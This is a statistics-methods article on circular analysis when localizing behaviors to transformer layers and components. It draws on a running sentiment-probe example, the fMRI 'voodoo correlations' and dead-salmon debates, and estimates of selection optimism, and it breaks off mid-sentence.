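# Circular inference when localizing behaviors to model layers and components

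## What a localization claim is and where circularity enters

Circular analysis is the statistical error of using the same data to choose what to measure and to measure it, then reporting the result as if the choice had been made independently of the data. Brain-imaging researchers, who found the error in many of their field's published studies, call it double dipping. It is also a risk in research on the internals of artificial neural networks, because much of that research consists of searching through layers and components.

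A localization claim states that a behavior or a piece of information depends on, or sits in, a named part of a model, for example that a model represents the sentiment of a sentence at layer 19. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of studying a network's mechanisms. A researcher can take the network apart and work out what each part does, or can start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. Most localization claims come from the second approach. The researcher tries many parts, scores each one and keeps the part with the highest score. If the paper then reports that same score as its result, the score will on average be too high, and it can look good even when no part of the model has anything to do with the concept.

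### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two halves. The attention half contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feedforward half then processes each token's vector separately, using many neurons that each compute a single number. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

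Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding its own result, and the heads within a layer work independently of one another. Because the contributions are added together, it is easy to isolate one component's contribution and replace it. What a layer writes also stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Information available at layer 18 is usually still there at layers 19 and 20, so neighboring layers tend to get similar scores, and noise can easily determine which one scores highest.

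"Component" means anything a search can range over: a layer, a head, a neuron, a learned feature (a direction in the activations extracted by a training procedure), or a connection between parts. These are not necessarily the natural units of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

The example throughout is a small imaginary study of a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the same dimensions as the real model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). A researcher has 200 labeled sentences from film reviews and wants to use them to find where the model represents sentiment, meaning whether a sentence is positive or negative.

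### What the methods measure

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing that input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that probe accuracy measures how much of the property a simple classifier can recover from those activations. Accuracy does not measure whether the model uses the property. In the example, the researcher runs a layer sweep, training 32 probes, one per layer, on a thousand other sentences and scoring each on the 200. Suppose the layer 19 probe scores highest, with 174 correct (87%), and the layer 20 probe gets 172.

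Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output and measuring how the model's behavior changes. The replacement may be zeros, an average over many inputs, the activation from one other input, or the activation from a noisy version of the same input. The choice matters because zeros and noise can push a model into states that ordinary text never produces, and a drop in performance may then reflect the unusual state more than the component's role.

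Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a carefully matched input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists the names causal tracing and interchange intervention for this method. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was sufficient to cause the shift. In practice, researchers repeat this across many layers, positions, and pairs of prompts.

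Steering adds a vector to the activations and measures how far the output moves in the intended direction. The experimenter has to pick a layer here too, and no single layer suits every behavior. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested steering on models trained to have quirks. In the models with a quirk about Italian food, steering worked considerably better at a middle layer than at later ones. In the models with a quirk about military submarines, it worked better at the later layers.

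Circuit discovery scores a model's components and the connections between them, keeps those that pass some threshold, and presents them as the circuit that carries out the behavior. The usual test is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when the researcher ablates everything else. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), scoring every connection exactly takes two runs of the model per connection per prompt. Most studies of larger models therefore use faster approximations based on gradients.

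### One study as a pipeline

These methods all score each candidate in a list. A selection step then ranks the candidates and keeps some, and an evaluation step measures the effect that the researcher reports for the ones kept. The same sentences can be used twice at several points in this process.

| Stage | In the sentiment sweep | How the same sentences can enter twice |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 32 layers | The researcher looks at first results, then drops some layers or reads a different token position |
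| Score | Probe accuracy on 200 sentences | The probe trains on the sentences that later score it |
| Selection step | Keep the layer with the highest accuracy | The 200 sentences rank the layers, which is harmless until someone uses them again |
| Evaluation step | Report the accuracy at layer 19 | The sentences that ranked the layers also supply the reported number |

The best-known form of this mistake is training and scoring a probe on the same sentences. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues point out in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can separate 100 points perfectly, even when both groups of points come from the same distribution. The imaginary model's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe fitted to 200 sentences could reproduce practically any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips. The researcher in the example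 avoided this by training the probes on different sentences from those used to score them.

The reuse at the evaluation step is easier to miss because each of the 32 accuracies is valid on its own, since every probe was tested on sentences it had not trained on. But the researcher fitted the choice of layer 19 to the 200 sentences, picking from 32 possible values, much as training fitted the probe's weights. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat selection as a weighting that uses only zeros and ones, and they show that selecting on all the data biases the results even if the data are then split cleanly into training and test halves.

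Using data twice is not always wrong. By their definition, it is a problem when the reported statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, that is, if there were no effect to find. The dependence is clear when a researcher selects the layer with the highest accuracy and reports that same accuracy. It is harder to judge when the researcher picks layer 19 by probe accuracy, then patches layer 19 on the same 200 sentences and reports the patching effect. Patching is a different measurement, but a sentence whose sentiment happens to stand out at layer 19 may raise both numbers. Changing the method therefore does not establish independence, and the researcher would have to argue for it.

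### What is random when the model is not

A trained network is a fixed function, so the same sentence produces the same activations each time, apart from small numerical differences. This raises the question of what a standard error, or noise, could refer to.

Whether a result has sampling error depends on the claim. "The layer-19 probe labels 174 of these 200 sentences correctly" and "layer 19 scored highest of the 32 on these 200 sentences" have none, because they describe only those 200 sentences, and repeating the calculation will confirm them. But researchers usually want to make a claim about sentiment, or at least about sentiment in film reviews. That claim does have sampling error, because the 200 sentences are a sample of what they might have collected.

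Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this view to language model tests. The questions in a test are a sample from a large unseen population, and the average score on the test estimates the average over that population. Miller splits the variance of this estimate into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. Using next-token probabilities instead of generated answers eliminates the second part. In a worked case where questions are marked right or wrong and their difficulty is spread evenly, this cuts the variance by two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions will reduce it. Probe accuracies and patching effects on logits also involve no generated text, but they still vary with the inputs sampled.

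The inputs to a patching study include the corrupted ones. The counterpart to "a delightful film" can be "a dreadful film" or "a tedious film", and the measured effect of a head may differ between the two. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects for the connections of GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, one input pair at a time. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. Because the effects were exact, this spread comes from real differences between inputs, not measurement error. When the effects were estimated with a popular gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

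Labels are another source of randomness, since a second annotator would have marked some sentences differently. Seeds are also a source, because they are the starting numbers for random steps such as setting a probe's initial weights, splitting sentences into training and test sets, and adding noise to a corrupted input. A researcher can search over seeds as well as layers, and the best result from five seeds at each of 32 layers is the best of 160 candidates.

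With the randomness in view, it is possible to say what a localization study tries to estimate. Write S(e, x, x′) for the effect of component e on input x when the replacement activation comes from the corrupted input x′. Méloux and colleagues define the target as the expected effect over the distribution D from which the pairs come:

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D.

Nobody can average over all of D, so the usual estimate is the mean over the n pairs in the sample:

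m(e) = (1/n) × [S(e, x₁, x₁′) + … + S(e, xₙ, xₙ′)].

For the sentiment probe, which needs no corrupted input, S is 1 when the probe at a given layer labels the sentence correctly and 0 when it does not, μ is the accuracy the trained probe would reach over unlimited such sentences, and m is the measured 87%. Miller's formula for right-or-wrong scores gives m a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

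First, the formula assumes independent draws, but sentences from the same review, or prompts from the same template, are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error three times as large after accounting for the grouping. Second, and more important here, m is right on average for a layer the researcher named in advance, but layer 19 was selected because it scored highest. A layer is more likely to score highest in a sample where its score is too high by chance. The amount by which a selected component's score exceeds its expected score on new data is called its selection optimism, or the winner's curse.

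### Three errors that can follow

An inflated effect for a real component is the mildest of them. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, distinguish finding where an effect is from estimating how large it is. Even when the selected places truly contain the effect, noise has influenced which places were selected, so their average effect is overestimated. If sentiment really is readable at layer 19, the localization claim is still correct, but the 87% figure is too high. This matters a good deal if someone is using the figure to decide whether a layer-19 probe is accurate enough to monitor a model in use.

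A search can also turn up an effect where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with an untrained BERT language model whose weights were random. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, summarized each layer's activations by their main directions of variation, and tested every pair of layer and direction for a correlation with sentiment. Some pairs passed the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, as some will in any large enough batch of tests. A researcher who reported only those pairs would seem to have found sentiment in a network that had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests removes this result. A probe on the same network also classified sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training set. Testing it on fresh sentences would not expose the mistake here, because random weights still preserve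 some information about which words a sentence contains. The probe's accuracy can therefore be genuine even though the network does not compute sentiment.

A study can also name the wrong component as the best even when the effect is real and about the right size. Layer 19 beat layer 20 by two sentences out of 200. Suppose the two probes disagreed on 14 sentences, with layer 19 right on eight of them and layer 20 right on six. By Miller's method for paired comparisons, the difference is 1 percentage point with a standard error of 1.9. Even this overstates the evidence for layer 19, because it ignores that the researcher picked these two layers for having the top scores. The data give almost no reason to prefer layer 19. Either layer will do for someone who only wants to read off sentiment, but a claim that the model represents sentiment at layer 19 in particular depends entirely on the comparison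 with the other layers.

More sentences would help if one layer is truly better, but not if several components carry the same information equally well, which the residual stream makes quite likely. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) raises this problem for methods that select a few neurons by penalizing a probe for each neuron it uses. When neurons have strongly correlated activity, the penalty may keep one and discard another that would have worked nearly as well. The selected set can predict the behavior very accurately without being the only set that does, so the paper recommends judging detection and localization separately.

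## What brain imaging learned from selecting and testing on the same data

Researchers who use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) face much the same search problem as those who study neural networks, and they argued about circular analysis in print from 2006 to 2010. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which changes where neurons are active. It divides the head into voxels, small blocks of tissue one to five millimeters on a side, and produces a new image of all of them every few seconds. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) gives a range of 40,000 to 500,000 voxels per image. Any task engages much of the brain, so researchers usually look at a contrast, the difference in a voxel's signal between two tasks or two kinds of stimulus.

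To get a result from these numbers, a researcher typically picks a group of voxels, called a region of interest, and averages the signal within it. The researcher can define the region by anatomy, such as everything inside the amygdala, or by function, such as every voxel that responded more to faces than to objects. Defining a region by function is a selection step like the one in the sentiment sweep, with voxels in place of layers.

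### One survey and two demonstrations

Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed every fMRI study that five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. Of these 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis in which the result was not independent of the selection. Another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to judge. A single circular analysis was enough for a paper to be counted, even if its main claim rested on other evidence, and the survey could not measure how large each distortion was, so the figures do not show that 42% of the papers were wrong.

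To see how large the distortions can get, the same team ran widely used analyses on data with a known answer. Their first example used real scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task the volunteers judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The team asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, reveals the object's category and the task the person is doing. They used all the scanning runs to select every voxel that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They split the data only after this selection, using odd-numbered runs for training and even-numbered runs for testing. They gave each test pattern the label of the training pattern it resembled more closely, so guessing would be right half the time.

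| Data | Voxels chosen on all runs | Voxels chosen independently of the test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans, object category | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Real scans, task | Above 90% | Chance |
| Random numbers | Above 90% | Chance |

The brain analysis split the runs into training and test sets only after using all of them to select voxels. By chance, some voxels differ between conditions in the same direction in both odd and even runs. Selecting on all the runs favors those voxels, so the training half then predicts the test half. As a result, an absent effect (task) looked as convincing as a real one (category). A researcher would make the same mistake by screening the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream on all 200 film-review sentences, keeping the ones that separate positive from negative, and only then dividing the sentences into two halves.

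Testing on the data used for selection can produce false positives even when the threshold corrects for the number of voxels tested, so the first example's uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001 cannot be the whole explanation. In the second example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels with a block of 100 at its center that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They added noise, mapped the contrast between A and D, and kept only clusters large enough to hold the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false positive, to 5%. The resulting region was in the right place. They then averaged the signal in that region, using the same data, and tested whether it responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, yet the test was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations and at p < 0.01 in nine, where a valid test would give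 about five and one.

The bias came from voxels at the edges of the region, which were included when noise raised their response to A and left out when noise lowered it. The correction guarded against falsely claiming that something in the area was active, but not against being wrong about what the area preferred.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues expect less distortion when the selected voxels must form one compact block than when they can come from anywhere, as in the decoding example. A set of neurons picked from all over a network is closer to the second case. They advised mapping everything, with a proper correction for multiple testing, where that answers the question. Otherwise, they advised using independent data unless the researcher can show that the selection does not affect the result.

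### Correlations above the ceiling

Vul and colleagues became suspicious of the extremely strong correlations that studies of emotion and personality were reporting between people's questionnaire scores and activity somewhere in their brains. In one study of 13 people, distress at being left out of a game correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a visual area to angry speech.

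Measurement error limits how high such a correlation should go. If the reliability of a measure is its correlation with itself on a repeat measurement, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

Vul and colleagues used generous reliability estimates of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI signals. With those reliabilities, even a perfect underlying relationship would give an expected correlation of only about 0.74. They collected 55 papers with 274 significant correlations, many of them above 0.74. The methods sections seldom made clear how the correlations had been computed, so Vul and colleagues wrote to the papers' authors to ask.

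Vul and colleagues received answers about 53 papers. In 28 of them, the researchers had correlated the questionnaire score with every voxel separately, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and it produced very high correlations. The scatterplots were tidy and had no outliers, so a clean plot does not rule out this error. For readers outside the field, they repeated the procedure with 3,315 stocks. They picked the stocks whose prices correlated most strongly with the temperature on an Alaskan island over ten trading days, and reported an average correlation of −0.87 from the same data.

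Selecting and testing on the same data can also create a false contrast between two places. In a study of jealousy that Vul and colleagues examined, the researchers picked a location in the insula for its correlation with jealousy in men and a location in the temporal lobe for its correlation in women. Activity in the insula location correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in the temporal location correlated at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. Selection inflated only one number in each pair, so random data could have produced the same apparent sex difference. The same mistake in a network would be to pick one attention head for its effect on dates and another for its effect on names, then report from the same prompts that each head is specialized.

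### The replies

Vul and colleagues' paper circulated online before publication as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and the journal printed it with several commentaries. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that the paper misdescribed what researchers were doing. In their account, a whole-brain search is a single test for where a correlation differs from zero. Researchers then report the correlation only to describe a place that has already passed that test, and use the scatterplot to check for outliers. They added that noise alone would rarely produce such large correlations at typical sample sizes, and that the inflation was only about 0.12 when they compared the circular and independent results in Vul and colleagues' own collection.

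The statisticians Nichols and Poline (2009) argued in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* that if the search uses a valid correction, most or all of the voxels that survive it are true positives, so examples built from pure noise are irrelevant. They also objected that the ceiling of 0.74 applies to the correlation in the whole population, and the correlation in a sample of 25 people can easily be 0.4 higher or lower. Selecting the highest values raises the reported figure further, which they considered self-evident. They thought the problem was labeling, and that the papers should have said plainly that the correlations came after a search and were not comparable with ordinary ones.

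In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search is a sound way to find nonzero correlations. They objected to the size of the reported correlations and how people used them. They quoted a paper co-written by Lieberman that compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire result and concluded that the brain measure explained nearly five times as much variance, 74% against 16%. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the defense that the correlations were only descriptive.

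They also rejected the estimate of 0.12 because inflation varies between studies with the noise and the true effect, so no single figure can be subtracted from every result. The studies that had reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 people, compared with the 18 typical of the collection. Of the 78 correlations above their ceiling, 66 came from circular analyses. They knew of only one circular correlation that anyone had recomputed on independent data. When Poldrack and Mumford did so, it fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, which cut the variance explained by about half, from roughly 66% to 31%.

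Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples. Suppose a researcher scans 20 people and tests ten regions picked from an anatomical atlas without using the data. Suppose also that the true correlation is 0.4 in every region. At a threshold of p < 0.005, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be significant. Each region has only a 13% chance of reaching significance, and the correlations that do average 0.69. The published figure is therefore far too high, even though the researcher has not double dipped in the usual sense of using the same data to choose the regions.

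Yarkoni's argument overlaps with that of Vul and colleagues, because keeping only the significant results is itself a selection on noisy estimates. In their reply, Vul and colleagues compared this to the file drawer in which unsuccessful studies disappear. A circular analysis does the same thing within a single study by discarding thousands of voxels. Yarkoni adds that the inflation depends heavily on how noisy the estimates are, so selecting in a principled way does not make up for a tiny sample. He cites two studies from one group that looked at the same personality trait and brain area. With 14 people the correlations were between −0.63 and −0.84, and with 53 people the correlation was −0.28.

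Low statistical power also makes diffuse effects look highly localized. If a trait has a weak relationship with half the brain, a small study will detect it in only a few spots and overestimate its strength there. The same could happen in a search over attention heads with a few dozen prompts. Many heads might each contribute a little, but the study would report three important ones.

### What the two sides agreed on

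The disagreement narrowed in 2010, when Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols, Poldrack and Vul, who had been on different sides, each answered the same 14 questions and then listed the points they all agreed on. They agreed that circular analysis was a real problem in their field, that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so, and that a circular estimate is not a useful measure of effect size. They also agreed that inference from a circular analysis is never acceptable. They considered a search across the whole brain valid if it controls either the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. Finally, they agreed that nobody should discourage exploration, provided that researchers label it as exploration.

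Vul and Nichols disagreed on whether a paper should ever print a circular estimate. Vul saw no good reason to, since the number can only mislead. Nichols would allow it if it was clearly labeled and a valid test had already established that the effect exists. They disagreed because they had different views of what a study is for. Nichols thought researchers lacked the time and money to find an effect in one group of volunteers and measure it in a second, so they have to choose between finding and measuring. Vul replied, in effect, that finding a nonzero effect teaches very little, because with enough data most brain areas would show some relationship to most tasks. Researchers want to know which area matters most, and that requires comparing effect sizes.

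This last point applies quite strongly to neural networks. In a model where every layer writes to a shared stream, ablating almost any component will change the output slightly, so testing whether the effect is exactly zero gives little evidence of where a behavior is located. A localization claim therefore depends on the estimated effect sizes, which selection distorts.

The five also concluded that what counts as independent data depends on the claim. A researcher needs different people in the second data set to make a claim about people in general, but separate scanning runs of the same people are enough for a claim about a region in those people's brains.

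### The dead salmon

The best-known cautionary tale from this period concerns a different error, failing to correct for the number of tests. In work first presented as a conference poster in 2009, Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Following the protocol for human volunteers, they asked it to judge each person's emotion. They then tested each voxel for a difference between the photographs and rest, using an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. No voxels passed when they controlled either the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate.

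At a threshold of 0.001, about one voxel in a thousand passes by chance, so a few active voxels in a dead fish are expected. This error, uncorrected multiple testing, arises in the search itself, whereas double dipping happens afterwards, at the evaluation step. Correcting for the number of tests fixes the salmon error, but proper correction did not prevent the 20 false positives in Kriegeskorte and colleagues' simulated region. The untrained language model described earlier is a similar control to the salmon, and later sections return to such controls.

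The two errors are most harmful together. If an uncorrected search picks out noise, a circular measurement of the same voxels will make the noise look like a large and orderly effect. In the 2010 paper, Poldrack thought this combination was the most likely source of serious errors, and Nichols considered uncorrected thresholds a bigger source of false positives than circularity.

A correction can also fail because researchers misapply it. Several of the studies that Vul and colleagues examined required a cluster of at least 10 neighboring voxels, each at p < 0.005, and cited earlier simulations as evidence that this threshold was very strict. The study of social rejection claimed a false-positive probability below one in a million per voxel. Vul and colleagues ran that study's settings through standard software and found that pure noise would produce at least one such cluster in nearly every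 scan. Even if the brain filled only a tenth of the imaged volume, noise would produce one 60% of the time. The earlier simulations had covered a single flat slice with much less smoothing, but the researchers had applied the result to a whole volume. Most papers in the collection did not make this mistake, but the mistake had passed review at *Science*.

### The dispute over functional localizers

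One way to get independent data for the measurement is to run a short extra scan, called a functional localizer, only to find the region. Neuroscientists were already arguing about this method in 2006. The usual example is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to objects. A researcher shows each volunteer faces and objects for a few minutes, marks the patch in that person's brain, and then measures its response in separate scans that test the hypothesis.

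Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defended functional localizers mainly because brains differ. The face area's coordinates vary from person to person, so a region defined from the group average takes in neighboring tissue and blurs the result. In their data, the face area was more selective for faces when they located it in each person separately. They also valued keeping the data used to choose a region separate from the data used to test it. In what they called "voxel-sniffing", a researcher predicts that a region will respond more to task A than to task B, searches the region for the voxel that shows this best, and presents that voxel's response as evidence. Noise that helps a voxel get chosen then also counts in favor of the hypothesis. A separate localizer prevents this. It also reduces tens of thousands of tests to a handful, which makes small effects easier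 to detect. In a database of published imaging studies that they cite, 49% of the 1,705 articles reporting p-values for brain locations gave only values uncorrected for the number of tests.

Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006), in *A critique of functional localisers*, argued that a separate localizer is often unnecessary and can give a biased and overly narrow picture. They saw it as one part of a larger experiment, run separately. Suppose the localizer compares faces with objects, and the main experiment compares attended with ignored faces. They would instead show attended and ignored faces and objects in one session, which is called a factorial design. The researcher can then find the voxels that prefer faces, test the effect of attention in them, and check whether attention changes the preference for faces, rather than assuming that it doesn't, as a separate localizer does.

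Friston and Henson (2006), in their *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, argued that a study that looks only at the face area cannot show that an effect is specific to it, because the effect may also be present in many unexamined places. Averaging over a region also assumes that its voxels behave alike. They dismissed the claim about statistical power, because anyone can restrict a whole-brain analysis to a small region and correct for fewer tests. They thought that splitting the data between a localizer and a main experiment only wastes some of it.

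The two camps disagreed less about circularity than their tone suggests. Friston and Henson took it for granted that researchers should not test an effect in voxels chosen using that same effect. They thought it was safe to choose the voxels using a different effect from the same session, while Saxe and colleagues preferred separate data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues later showed that using a single session is safe only under conditions that a researcher has to check, which a later section covers along with localizers for language models. The warning about specificity applies to both approaches, because an independent localizer allows a fair measurement of the region it identifies but provides no information about other regions.

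### Practice since then

Researchers now address the charge of circularity, sometimes in advance. *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information* (2019) includes a passage headed "A note on circularity". The experimenters had chosen a brain region because its fMRI signal carried information about the stimulus, and then correlated that information with the strength of certain brain waves. They argue that the choice could bias the correlation only if the brain waves also carried information about the stimulus, and they report moderate evidence that the waves did not. The 2009 papers asked for this kind of argument for independence, but its strength here depends on that moderate evidence.

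*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) used a stricter design. The researchers searched the whole brain in one half of their data and publicly registered the relationships they found before looking at the other half. In the first half, they found a negative relationship between conservative or liberal views on social issues and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex, a location that an earlier study had also reported. The relationship did not replicate in the second half. Without the split, they would have had a significant result that agreed with the literature.

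Some of the reported correlations have also been smaller in later research. One of the studies on Vul and colleagues' list had found correlations of 0.52 to 0.72 between empathy questionnaires and activity in two brain areas, one of them the insula. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* (2020) reported correlations of 0.23 and 0.27 between insula activity and a scale of personal distress, with p-values that imply a sample of about 120 people. The tasks and scales differed, so this is not a direct replication, but smaller correlations are what we would expect if Yarkoni's argument is right.

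*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists circular analysis among well-known mistakes that still appear in journals. In its example, which doesn't involve a brain map, a researcher finds that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, then splits the neurons by how active they were before treatment and finds that the two groups respond differently. But neurons that measured low partly by chance will tend to measure higher the next time, and those that measured high partly by chance will tend to measure lower, whatever the treatment does.

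Failures to correct for multiple tests have also persisted. Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, reviewed 86 imaging studies of how language recovers after a stroke and found that inadequate correction was pervasive and that only a few of the field's claims had strong support. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, found what he calls a circular analysis of knowledge in 56% of the studies he evaluated. In this different mistake, researchers present as a discovery something that already follows from established knowledge, so the percentage is not comparable to the 42% from 2008. None of these reviews counted the same thing as the 2008 survey, so they show that the problem persists but not whether it has become rarer.

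### Where networks differ from brains

Some of these problems are much easier to solve in a neural network than in brain imaging, because new data are often cheap. Scanning 50 people is a major expense, so Nichols had good reason to object to running everything twice. The researcher with the film reviews can usually get another 200 labeled sentences and run them through the model in seconds. Larger samples also reduce the inflation that Yarkoni described. The standard error of a weak correlation is roughly one divided by the square root of the sample size, so it is about 0.22 with 20 people and 0.02 with 2,000 sentences. But when a study needs expert labels, carefully matched pairs of prompts, or examples of a behavior the model rarely shows, researchers are as tempted to use the data twice as neuroscientists were.

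A researcher can also record every unit of a network, while a voxel gives a delayed and blurred signal from the blood supply of a great many cells. A paper can publish the scores of all the heads or layers, which avoids selection altogether. But there is also more to search. The imaginary 32-layer model would have 524,288 neurons if, as is common, each feedforward half had four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. That is slightly more than the largest number of voxels in Vul and colleagues' range, before counting token positions or the connections between components.

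Researchers also have the advantage of being able to intervene on a network. Imaging shows that activity in an area accompanies a task, but no one can rerun the same moment in the same person with that activity replaced. Activation patching makes this possible in a network, and the measured effect on that prompt is exact. The effect varies from one prompt to the next, though, so the choice of component still depends on which prompts were in the sample.

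When a volunteer sees the same pictures in two scanning runs, the noise differs between them, so researchers can use the second run to check a region they chose in the first. A trained network is a fixed function, so running the same prompts again gives the same result, and the check requires new prompts.

Location is also simpler within a single model. Everyone who downloads the same weights has the same layer 19, so the variation between people that Saxe and colleagues based their argument on does not arise. Similar variation does arise between separately trained models, where a head with the same number may do something else. By the standard of the 2010 paper, a study of one network resembles a study of one volunteer. New prompts can support a claim about that network, but a claim about language models in general requires more than one network, however many prompts are tested.

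Inflated results are also less likely to raise suspicion in studies of model components. Vul and colleagues began investigating because published correlations were higher than the reliability of the measures should have allowed. An accuracy of 87% for a sentiment probe doesn't exceed any such limit, so if its true accuracy on new sentences were 83%, readers couldn't tell from the reported figure.

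## Estimating how much a search inflates the result

Readers of the film-review study can estimate how inflated the 87% could be if they know how many layers the researcher tried and how many sentences were used to score them. The calculation starts with a worst case in which all the layers are equally good, so noise alone determines which one scores highest.

### When every component is equally good

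Suppose that L components all have the same true score μ, and that their measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard error s. Component i then scores μ + s × zᵢ, where zᵢ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and

best measured score = μ + s × max(z₁, …, z_L).

The largest z averages more than zero, even though each individual z averages zero. With two components, the larger of z₁ and z₂ equals their midpoint plus half the distance between them. The midpoint averages zero and half the distance averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, so even a choice between two equal candidates has a selection optimism of about 0.56 × s.

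For more candidates, write e(L) for the expected value of the largest z. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula that reduces to

e(L) = L × ∫ x × Φ(x)^(L−1) × φ(x) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. One component lands at x, the other L − 1 all land below it, and any of the L could be the one on top. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, tabulates the values for small searches, including 2.07 for 32 candidates. For larger ones, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a formula that works up to 100 million candidates:

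e(L) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln L) + 0.942)⁴.

It gives 3.24 for 1,000 candidates. The selection optimism is then s × e(L).

Suppose that probes at all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 test sentences, the standard error s is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The best layer will on average score 2.07 × 3.2 = 6.7 points too high, so its reported accuracy would be near 77% even though it is no better than the other 31. With 2,000 sentences, s falls to about 1 point and the average overestimate falls to about 2 points.

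| Components searched | e(L) | Excess with 200 sentences (points) | Excess with 2,000 sentences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| 524,288 | 4.74 | 15.4 | 4.9 |

The excess grows slowly with the size of the search. Going from 32 candidates to 1,000 raises it by only about half, while testing on ten times as many sentences cuts it by more than two thirds. But searches over neurons are very large. The last row uses the number of neurons in the imaginary model. If all of them classified sentiment at chance, we would still expect the best one to get about 67% of 200 sentences right.

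These figures are averages over many possible samples. The approximation that Balakrishnan's team give for the spread of the maximum puts the standard deviation of the best of 32 scores at about 0.49 × s, or 1.6 points in the example with 200 sentences. One study might report 75% and another 79% from the same 32 mediocre layers.

### Shared errors and clear winners

Real layers differ in accuracy, and their errors are not independent. Both facts usually reduce the inflation, so s × e(L) is a useful ceiling. The selected layer's error cannot exceed the largest error among all the layers, and positive correlation between the errors lowers that largest error. At an accuracy of 87% on 200 sentences, s is 2.4 points, so the ceiling for a sweep of 32 layers is about 4.9 points.

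Errors are correlated because the same sentences score every layer. A sarcastic review will probably mislead the probes at layers 18, 19 and 20 alike. If every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ, each error splits into a part that all layers share and a part of its own, as in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026):

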